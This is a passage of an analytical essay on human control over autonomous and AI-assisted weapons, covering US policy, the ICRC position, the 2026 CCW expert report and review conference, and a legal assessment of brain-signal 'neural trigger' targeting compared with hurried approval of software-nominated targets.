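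Each part of Kwik's standard can be checked against records. An inspector could compare the commander's prediction from before the attack with the damage assessment made afterwards. Over many attacks, this would show whether the predictions were accurate, which an inspector can't learn from a record of who approved what.

### "Appropriate" judgment in US policy

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". US officials have explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment includes deciding when, where and why to use a weapon and doesn't always mean manual control.

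More specifically, the directive requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to readily understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The military must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise their use must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

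A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software may still find, point out and rank possible targets. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, while semi-autonomous ones generally don't. The definition sets no minimum for how carefully the operator has to select targets. A weapon could therefore avoid senior review even if its operator selects targets with a hurried click, although the general duty to allow appropriate judgment would still apply.

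The United States doesn't want a more specific international formula. According to Articles of War's *Human Responsibility Retained*, US delegations to UN talks have consistently opposed fixed phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

Critics complain that nobody knows what such phrases require, and they are partly right. In 2025 the chair of the UN talks had to ask governments which features of the context should determine how much control was needed, and when. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that he also asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system chose its target. Governments that disagree on that question could agree to the same wording and still build very different weapons.

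"Appropriate levels" is no more precise than "meaningful control", so vagueness is a poor reason to prefer the American wording. Lawyers already apply vague terms in the law of war, such as "excessive" and "feasible", by arguing about cases, and they can do the same here. People may disagree about whether ten minutes and four documents are "sufficient" for a decision, but a screen that hides the date of a seven-year-old photograph is insufficient on any reasonable reading.

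Campaigners have a different worry about making control depend on context. In a statement to the UN talks, Human Rights Watch (2025) recalled that supporters of cluster munitions had described them as safe against tanks in a desert, but armies then used them repeatedly in cities and towns. On this view, the control available should determine where an army may use a weapon. An army shouldn't be free to decide that a difficult setting calls for less control.

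### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict and those that target people, and to restrict all others. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of unlawful killings. Those at risk include civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

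The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it is protected again once they get off, and they might do so before an autonomous weapon sent against the bus arrives. A tank is much less likely to change its status while the weapon is on its way.

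The ICRC's delegate told governments that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks. The ICRC's standard can therefore be tested by asking whether the users could anticipate, direct and limit what the weapon would do in that place and at that time.

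### The UN expert group's report

Governments have negotiated over these ideas in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The group spent three years working on "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four drafts between December 2025 and the final report in September 2026.

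The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to achieve it:

- A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and giving due regard to ethics.
- Limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects.
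- No significant change to the mission by the system itself without human intervention, including through machine learning.
- A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.
- A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

Under the draft, states should also reduce automation bias as far as possible, provide understandable controls and train operators in what the weapon can and can't do. Inspectors could test most of these measures, for instance by checking the settings for area and duration, or by ordering a deactivation during an exercise and timing it.

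The group officially adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Delegates had agreed to "stop the clock" that evening, and according to Human Rights Watch they finished in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch considers the report significantly weaker than the earlier, widely supported text, and blames changes that Russia, the United States and others insisted on. The table combines Human Rights Watch's account with statements by the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

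| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | References to design and development removed |
| Manufacture and transfer | States to refrain if a weapon cannot be used lawfully | Paragraph removed |
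| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not mentioned by name | Added in a 2026 draft, then removed |

The four terms in the last row are in the July draft, and the ICRC called them essential to keep, but they are not in the December draft. The December draft required that people be able to anticipate a weapon's effects and understand its abilities and limits. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued that such understanding depends on predictability, reliability and traceability, among other things.

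The proposed standards seem to have survived until the last two days. The chair presented a revised draft on 3 September and defended a paragraph containing terms that some delegations did not accept as agreed law, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. Armenia welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability the same day. The chair had also softened the paragraph so that states would have to ensure only that people could understand the weapon, not that they did. An army might meet that condition by providing a good manual, even if nobody had read it.

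Part of the idea of explainability remains. When the chair presented the final report the following week, he described a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This is close to what Kwik means by prediction. The loss of explainability may matter more for nominated targets, because Article 36's information condition requires someone to be able to say why the software chose an object.

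The change in word order also worried several governments. Pakistan objected during the final week that if "human" applies only to "judgment", readers may conclude that a machine can do the controlling. Norway was very sceptical of the change because it already considered the earlier wording, which put "human" before both words, a major concession. But Israel preferred the new order because "human judgment and control" might suggest that someone has to supervise the weapon continuously. The UK thought the new phrase better reflected how armed forces work, since human mechanisms are only some of the controls they use.

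Accounts differ on which law the report covers. Human Rights Watch says the text now refers only to international humanitarian law, the law of war, while the chair described it as covering "international law applicable in armed conflict". Norway had argued that wording like the chair's would include human rights law wherever it applies in war, so the difference could matter to a future court.

The report doesn't settle whether any of this is obligatory either. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said hours before the report was adopted that, in its view, "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. A post on Articles of War concludes that the report does little more than restate existing law, which is a fair description of its legal force. Even so, 128 states now have an agreed list to argue from.

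### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that a user of such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A weapon that can't fire until a person clicks would normally fall outside the definition, however little the person thinks before clicking.

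The chair narrowed this gap in a statement before the adoption. He explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended, so it covers a weapon that can attack by itself even if its makers meant someone to approve every target. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that planners have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation, from a category within which the system picks its own targets. Approving such a category doesn't take a weapon out of the definition.

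### Whether limits set in advance are enough

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argues that people can control a weapon adequately by limiting it beforehand, without anyone taking part in the decision at the moment of attack. Several governments took a similar position during the final week of talks. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and an operator has no time to intervene usefully. Israel maintained that people can exercise judgment through design, mission planning and activation, and that the law doesn't require a human determination for each use.

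This is convincing for some weapons. If a ship's crew checks for aircraft and then lets a gun shoot down missiles over open sea for ten minutes, the gun may be under better human control than a weapon whose targets a rushed officer approves with a button. The crew has made a real decision about a situation it understands, and little is likely to change in ten minutes.

The argument gets weaker as the mission gets longer or the surroundings less stable, as with the diverted road. Norway objected that a draft paragraph could be read to mean that a determination made before activation is always sufficient. It cited the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I, which requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Norway asked that people still be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon whenever the law calls for one, but not that a person watch it at all times.

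Pakistan's delegate identified what may be the real disagreement, which is whether the standard should require only care or also the capacity to act on new information. A commander who prepared diligently has met a standard of care, whatever the weapon was capable of doing afterwards. But if he had no means of recalling the weapon, he could not have acted on what he learned later, so he would fail a standard that also required capacity.

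An acceptable rule would probably allow limits set in advance to replace the person at the moment of attack, provided the limits are tight enough that nothing relevant is likely to change before they expire. This condition is testable, because planners would have to state what they expected to stay the same, for how long and on what evidence, and say what would make them recall the weapon.

Governments also disagreed about whether the listed measures are compulsory. Israel and Canada saw them as tools to choose from according to the situation. The ICRC insisted that all of them apply to every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. It noted that some are already modest, because they require only that users be able to do something, such as switch the weapon off.

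Bangladesh's delegation warned against human involvement that becomes "merely remote or procedural", and Nigeria's warned against involvement that is "nominal or ineffective". Both were discussing the draft's reference to direct or indirect control, but their concern applies equally to approval by a person, because a perfunctory click is direct and can still be nominal.

### The November 2026 review conference

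The expert group's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. The parties agreed to work for another two years. According to A News, the new mandate allows a group of experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

Supporters of a treaty had wanted much more. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Campaigners had asked for a mandate to negotiate one within a year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion alone would not resolve the outstanding issues.

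Russia led the opposition and used delaying tactics from the first day, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian's reporting. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that human control is important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. The United States was also unwilling to commit to binding rules, though diplomats said its delegates, unlike Russia's, had looked for a compromise. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, also lists Israel among the opponents.

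The position of European governments is less clear. Antena 3 says that European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, supported a new protocol or were open to one. But it also lists Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye among the countries that opposed a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. Perhaps some of them would have accepted a protocol even though they didn't prefer one.

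More than 100 states favoured a new treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Human Rights Watch had counted 76 in September. According to the ICRC, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly committee's resolution in October that called for negotiating an instrument. These figures probably measure different things, since a government can vote for negotiations in New York without accepting a binding treaty in Geneva.

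Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Because the CCW works by consensus, any one party can block a binding protocol again in 2028. In March, the chair of the expert group said that some countries might then pursue a separate treaty elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Governments did this for cluster munitions in 2008, and that treaty binds only the states that joined it.

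## The two arrangements measured against the standards

Governments have given themselves two more years to write rules, but the proposed standards are already specific enough to apply to both forms of confirmation. The table applies six conditions from those standards to the neural trigger, the neural flag, perfunctory approval of the kind reported for Lavender, and a full review of every nomination. The entries for the neural flag and the full review are based on a reviewer who has the complete file and time to read it.

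| Condition | Neural trigger | Neural flag with review | Perfunctory approval | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone knows why this is a target and what is around it | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A conscious, informed decision starts the attack | No | Yes | Conscious but uninformed | Yes |
| A reason not to attack changes the answer | No | Yes, if the reviewer can see it | Only if it is obvious | Yes, if the reviewer can see it |
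| Commanders can predict and limit the effects of this attack | Only where there are no civilians | Usually | No | Usually |
| Someone can stop this strike | No | Yes | On paper | Yes |
| Someone who understands the system's errors answers for the result | Doubtful | Yes, if the army names that person | Doubtful | Yes, if the army names that person |

If a hurried click follows a neural flag, the arrangement belongs under perfunctory approval, whatever the electrode cap contributed.

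The soldier using the neural trigger chooses to switch the system on for the next ten minutes, before he has seen anyone. A defender of the system could cite that choice to dispute the "no" for a conscious decision, but it isn't a decision about a particular person. If he then sits still and watches the screen, the gun will fire at the first figure his brain picks out. The hurried reviewer does decide something about a particular man, although he knows almost nothing about the man.

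Prediction is harder to judge. A commander who knows the army classifier's record could predict that if ten unarmed people walk past, the computer will mark about four of them as targets. Even if the prediction is accurate, he learns from it only that he must not use the weapon there. The officers who used Lavender were reportedly in a similar position, since they knew its error rate but not which names were wrong.

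The neural flag does as well as full review because a person examines everything that might lead to an attack. The table omits two drawbacks: the reviewer may defer to the flag, and he never sees the images that evoked no response. If one of those images shows a launcher, the army misses a target but does not attack anyone by mistake.

### Koecke's weapons review

Koecke assesses the neural trigger through a weapons review, the legal check that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The review tests whether a weapon's normal or expected use would break the law, so a weapon that fails is unlawful even before it is deployed.

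She first has to show that the review covers a soldier with a brain implant. In her view he is part of a weapon system, because an enemy who captured the armed vehicle couldn't use it without the soldier's brain, as he could use a captured rifle. The soldier isn't a weapon himself, because he keeps his freedom of action and can leave the system. He therefore remains a combatant and also becomes part of a means of warfare, so the review has to cover him together with the implant, the computer, the vehicle and the gun.

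Koecke then compares two interfaces. With the active one, the soldier steers a camera, finds a target and imagines pressing a button. He can hesitate and look around first, so she finds it as lawful as existing remote-controlled weapons. With the reactive one, the neural trigger, the gun still fires ordinary bullets at particular people, but she doubts whether the soldier can apply distinction and proportionality if he doesn't control when the order goes out.

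Additional Protocol I does not mention meaningful human control. Koecke borrows the idea from the debate on autonomous weapons, which is about whether people control a machine, and uses it as shorthand for the capacity to make sure that attacks are lawful. With brain-response confirmation, the question is whether the soldier controls his own subconscious.

An army might try to show in simulations that a soldier's brain responses match his later conscious judgment. Koecke objects that some risk of unlawful shots would remain, and that the duty to take feasible precautions continues after testing. One obvious precaution is to let the same soldier decide consciously. She accepts that an autonomous weapon might be defensible on this point because it might outperform people. She argues that a reactive interface has no such defence because it can at best equal the conscious decisions of the soldier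 whose brain it reads.

The army could answer that it needs the speed. Koecke replies that a legal ban would slow both sides equally, so neither would be at a disadvantage. She adds that an army can't justify a weapon by the pace of combat if its own choice of weapons created that pace.

Koecke then applies Kwik's three elements of control. The soldier can meet the requirement of awareness by learning the mission and finding out in simulations when his brain responses are reliable. He can also meet the requirement of weaponeering, because he can decide where the system is suitable and shut it down. He fails the requirement of context control. He can adjust the settings, but he can't supervise an attack and abort it, because the brain signal that orders the attack comes before he is aware of it. Koecke concludes that without that veto he can't ensure a lawful result, and that the reactive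 interface is unlawful from the outset.

### How well the argument holds

A reactive interface may sometimes do better than a conscious one. In some earlier experiments, brain recordings indicated the right answer when the person pressed the wrong button. More time to think can also make a judgment worse, as it did in the simulated drone mission when people changed their answers after a robot contradicted them. Their first answers were also conscious, so this result is not direct evidence about the P300.

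However, Koecke's conclusion doesn't depend on the strong claim. If brain recordings sometimes catch what a soldier misses, the army can keep that benefit without firing on the signal by showing him the result and letting him decide. Her argument only requires a conscious decision to be safer in general and feasible in practice. The best available comparison supports this, since the army volunteers seem to have made far fewer mistakes pressing a button than the classifier made reading their brain responses.

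Her reply about military need is weaker. She assumes that an adversary will obey the ban, and she overlooks other fast weapons, such as missiles and autonomous drones, that may determine how quickly forces must act whether or not anyone uses brain signals. She would have done better to argue from the laboratory timings that a neural trigger would save at most about 200 milliseconds over a button, which is a small military advantage compared with a known risk to civilians.

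The lack of a veto also doesn't make every such weapon unlawful. Nobody can veto a mine at the moment it explodes, yet the CCW restricts the use of many mines without banning them all. Koecke could answer that her standard is relative, because a brain interface always involves a person who could have made the decision consciously, and a mine doesn't. That answer is persuasive for a machine gun used among people, but less so for a ship's gun that fires when the operator's brain responds to a missile over empty sea. There the target's status is obvious, no civilians are nearby, and a veto would protect hardly anyone. A review of that gun might reach a different result, although the navy would have little reason to prefer it to an automatic one.

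Koecke acknowledges that dividing interfaces into active and reactive is a simplification, because researchers are working on hybrids that use both kinds of signal. If a hybrid used the P300 to find a target but waited for an imagined button press before firing, it would presumably pass her test.

She also acknowledges that lawyers may object to considering precautions in a weapons review. If precautions matter only in a specific attack, an army could lawfully develop and buy the neural trigger but would have to justify each use. This is her most important caveat, because it would replace a ban with a duty of care. In a town, the practical result might be the same, since an attacker would have trouble explaining why he hadn't asked the soldier to decide consciously when he could have.

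Koecke's analysis covers only wars between states, and each government reviews its own weapons. In the United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, told the UN expert group that states should conduct such reviews according to their own obligations. Koecke's conclusion is therefore a legal argument that a government could reject. It also rests on hypothetical facts, since she accepts that weapons of this kind may never exist.

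### The same reasoning applied to a hurried click

A targeting program that only nominates people doesn't fire anything, so an army might not submit it to a weapons review. Koecke cites legal writers who would require a review for such programs if they analyse data and supply targets, because they are integral to the attack. On that view, both Lavender and Maven need a weapons review.

The result would then depend largely on what the reviewing lawyers took to be the normal use. If they went by a rule that analysts must examine every target, the program could pass. If the army expected officers to approve a name after checking only that it belonged to a man, the lawyers would have to assess that procedure, and it would be hard to defend.

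Koecke's objection to relying on tests applies almost unchanged to Lavender. The Israeli army reportedly approved the system's use on the basis of a random sample. Like the simulation argument, this accepts a good average result in place of care in each attack. If soldiers must consciously judge each target however well the brain-response system has tested, officers must also examine each name on Lavender's list.

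Opening the file is also an obvious feasible precaution for the officer. An army that decided how many targets it wanted and how soon can't easily claim that it lacked the time.

By a simple count of Kwik's elements, perfunctory approval is, unexpectedly, the worse of the two arrangements. The soldier with the neural trigger can satisfy awareness and weaponeering and fails only on the veto. The hurried reviewer has a veto but fails on awareness, because he doesn't know why the software chose the man or who is in the house. Someone else has usually chosen the weapon, so weaponeering is missing too unless that person examined the target.

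Koecke presumes that a soldier who decides consciously can apply the law. She is right that he has the capacity, but the reported practice in Gaza suggests that an army can give its officers no reason to use it. This is a weak point in her treatment of conscious control. Her framework can account for it if it judges equipment separately from how an army uses it. The neural trigger does not meet the standard for equipment, because no order or training can give the soldier time to stop the shot. Approval by clicking meets it, but an army that uses it without examining the targets violates the duty to verify them in each attack.

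### A veto on paper

Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, argues that users of brain interfaces must be able to override them unconditionally. She suggests that a built-in fail-safe might increase human control over urgent decisions, for instance by letting someone accept or refuse an AI's proposed response to an incoming missile. A neural trigger without a veto clearly fails the override standard, while perfunctory approval seems to meet it because the reviewer can still reject targets.

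There are good reasons to let a weapon with a neglected veto pass as far as its equipment is concerned. It is easier to get people to use an existing veto than to add a missing one. And if such a weapon were as unlawful as one without any veto, an army would gain nothing legally by adding one.

The objection to counting a veto that nobody has time to use is that an army could then make almost any weapon compliant by adding a veto key. Koecke's reason for valuing the veto supports the objection. She wants a last check on whether the man is fighting or has merely shot a wolf, and a reviewer can't make that check without seeing the wolf.

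The answer should therefore depend on what is being approved. A lawyer deciding whether the army may buy the system should accept a working veto, provided that the screen and the expected workload allow people to use it. A commander deciding whether to begin an operation should want evidence that reviewers do use it, which a test with planted errors could provide. If reviewers approved all 50 wrong nominations in a realistic test, their underlying rate of approving wrong nominations would very probably be above 90 percent, and the commander should plan as if there were no veto.

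### Whether a treaty on autonomous weapons would cover them

A treaty requiring usable vetoes would help only if it applied to these systems. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening, and both arrangements include a human.

Whether the neural trigger meets the definition depends on whether a brain response is an intervention. The gun can't fire without that response, which suggests that the weapon falls outside the definition. But "intervening" normally means doing something that affects what happens next, and the soldier neither decides on the shot nor can prevent it.

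Koecke's classification offers another way to bring a neural trigger under the draft. If the soldier is part of the weapon system, no separate operator intervenes. But the draft describes a weapon system as a combination of weapons and "technological components", which hardly fits a brain, and Koecke insists that the soldier remains a combatant. She also concedes that the term "in the loop" fits these interfaces badly, because the order always comes from the operator, consciously or not. Under the current text, a government would find it easier to argue that a neural trigger falls outside a treaty than inside it.

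The word "identify" in the definition makes this worse. Earlier drafts covered weapons that could "select and engage" a target, and in September 2025 governments argued at length over adding "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Identification is the task that a neural trigger gives to the human brain. With the word included, defenders of the trigger can say that a person performs one of the three tasks, whereas under the older wording they would have had to show that the person also selected the target.

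A system that needs a person's click to approve a target also normally falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, unless the approval step is only a software setting that a commander can switch off. Under the chair's capability test, a weapon with that setting should count as autonomous even while people are still approving targets.

Lavender only produced a list, and people carried out the strikes. A drone that was loaded with the same list and hunted the men by itself would be harder to classify. It might fall outside the definition if the list counted as a specific group that planners had chosen. However, it is doubtful that an officer who approved 37,000 names without reading them chose the members of the group he authorised.

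The December draft tells states to reduce automation bias, but only for weapons covered by the definition. A reviewer who approves one nomination after another clearly shows this bias, yet because his click is a human intervention, the instruction would usually not protect the people on his list. Existing law still would, since the duties to verify targets and spare civilians apply to any attack.

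The definition could still change. In its August working paper, the ICRC (2026) urged governments not to weaken or narrow it. Stop Killer Robots had asked for a broad definition a year earlier, but Türkiye said for the record that it regards the paragraph as descriptive and open to later changes. Requiring a "deliberate" intervention would bring the neural trigger under the treaty but would not address perfunctory approval, because a careless click is deliberate. A treaty would therefore need a separate rule on how people must examine targets that software has nominated.

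Governments could also prohibit the neural trigger directly. Gielas mentions a possible ban on controlling weapons through brain interfaces and points to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a narrow class of weapon but not other lasers. Such a rule would still allow neural flags and medical devices. But it would ban the imagined button press that Koecke considers lawful, unless it covered only signals that people don't produce on purpose.

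### Neural interfaces at machine speed

Some researchers argue that brain interfaces will be needed to preserve human control, because people using their hands and eyes will be too slow. In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Christian Enemark examines this argument as it applies to fighter pilots who supervise armed, AI-enabled drones flying beside them. The US Air Force has envisaged up to five drones per jet. If the drones' software gave a pilot a list of targets during a fight, the pilot might not notice that a civilian aircraft had been wrongly marked as a threat.

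Enemark quotes a prediction by Anika Binnendijk and colleagues at RAND that brain interfaces could become the only way for people to keep pace with machines. In his own example, a pilot notices that a target is mislabeled and uses a brain signal to stop the missile sooner than his hand could. A neural trigger does the reverse, using the faster signal to attack. Stopping an attack is the best use of such an interface, and an army could build one for that purpose without letting any brain signal fire a weapon.

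Enemark nevertheless rejects it for two reasons. A captured pilot with an implant might still be able to summon a drone, so the enemy might refuse to treat him as a prisoner and kill him or cut the device out. Captors might also kill other pilots on suspicion. Lubell and Al-Khateeb describe a similar case, in which captors can't tell whether a soldier's interface is still active. A removable cap would avoid most of this problem, and Enemark limits the objection to implants.

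Enemark's other objection concerns moral agency. The interface he imagines also sends the drone's data directly into the pilot's brain. The pilot might come to feel at one with the AI, so that overriding it no longer made sense to him. A device meant to strengthen human control would then increase excessive trust in the machine. Enemark gives no experimental evidence of this, and a cap that only reads brain signals would not carry the same risk. The worry is still reasonable, because people in the drone experiments deferred to a machine that only displayed text.

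A simpler objection is that responding by hand rarely slows the decision much. If five drones each nominated a target every ten seconds, the pilot would have two seconds per target. Saving 200 milliseconds on the response would give him a tenth more time, which isn't enough to find out whether an aircraft is civilian. Flying near the drones saves more time because, according to Enemark, a satellite link to a distant operator can add a few seconds of delay.

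The brain signal would be useful when the pilot has already understood the mistake and only has to stop the missile. It can't help him understand a list that arrives too fast. In the Tempest fighter, which Britain is developing with Italy and Japan, helmet sensors would reportedly detect an overwhelmed pilot and let the AI take over. That may save an unconscious pilot's life, but if the AI took over targeting too, it would remove human control just when the pilot was struggling to exercise it.

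Enemark concludes that armies should require drones to be controllable without altering the pilot's brain. He doubts that armed forces will accept slower AI, because they want to outpace the enemy, and he does not resolve this difficulty. But if people can't keep up and shouldn't have brain interfaces, the AI has to slow down or operate within tighter limits. For attacks that could kill civilians, the better choice is to limit how many targets the system may present or attack in a given time, and accept the military disadvantage.

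### Who answers for a strike

Each arrangement leaves a named person responsible for a decision he may hardly have made. The soldier with the neural trigger switched the system on, but his commander told him what to look for, an engineer set the threshold and a classifier interpreted his brain signals. Gielas notes that the classifier makes it harder to tell whether a wrongful death came from the user's intention, a malfunction or a decoding error. She suggests that records of a soldier's stress and mental load could help investigators, though they would seriously compromise his privacy. Such records might show that he was exhausted, but a P300 to a rifle would not prove that he meant to kill the man holding it. The reviewer who clicked is easier to identify, and he did choose to approve. But if his superiors gave him 20 seconds and told him he need not open the file, punishing him alone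 would leave the people who designed the procedure unpunished. The December draft states that responsibility can't pass to a machine, which is right but doesn't settle how to divide it among people. The fairest rule would hold each person responsible for what he could have known and changed: the commander for the instructions and the pace, the engineer for errors he concealed or failed to test for, and the operator or reviewer for using a system he knew to be unreliable or ignoring a warning he had time to read.
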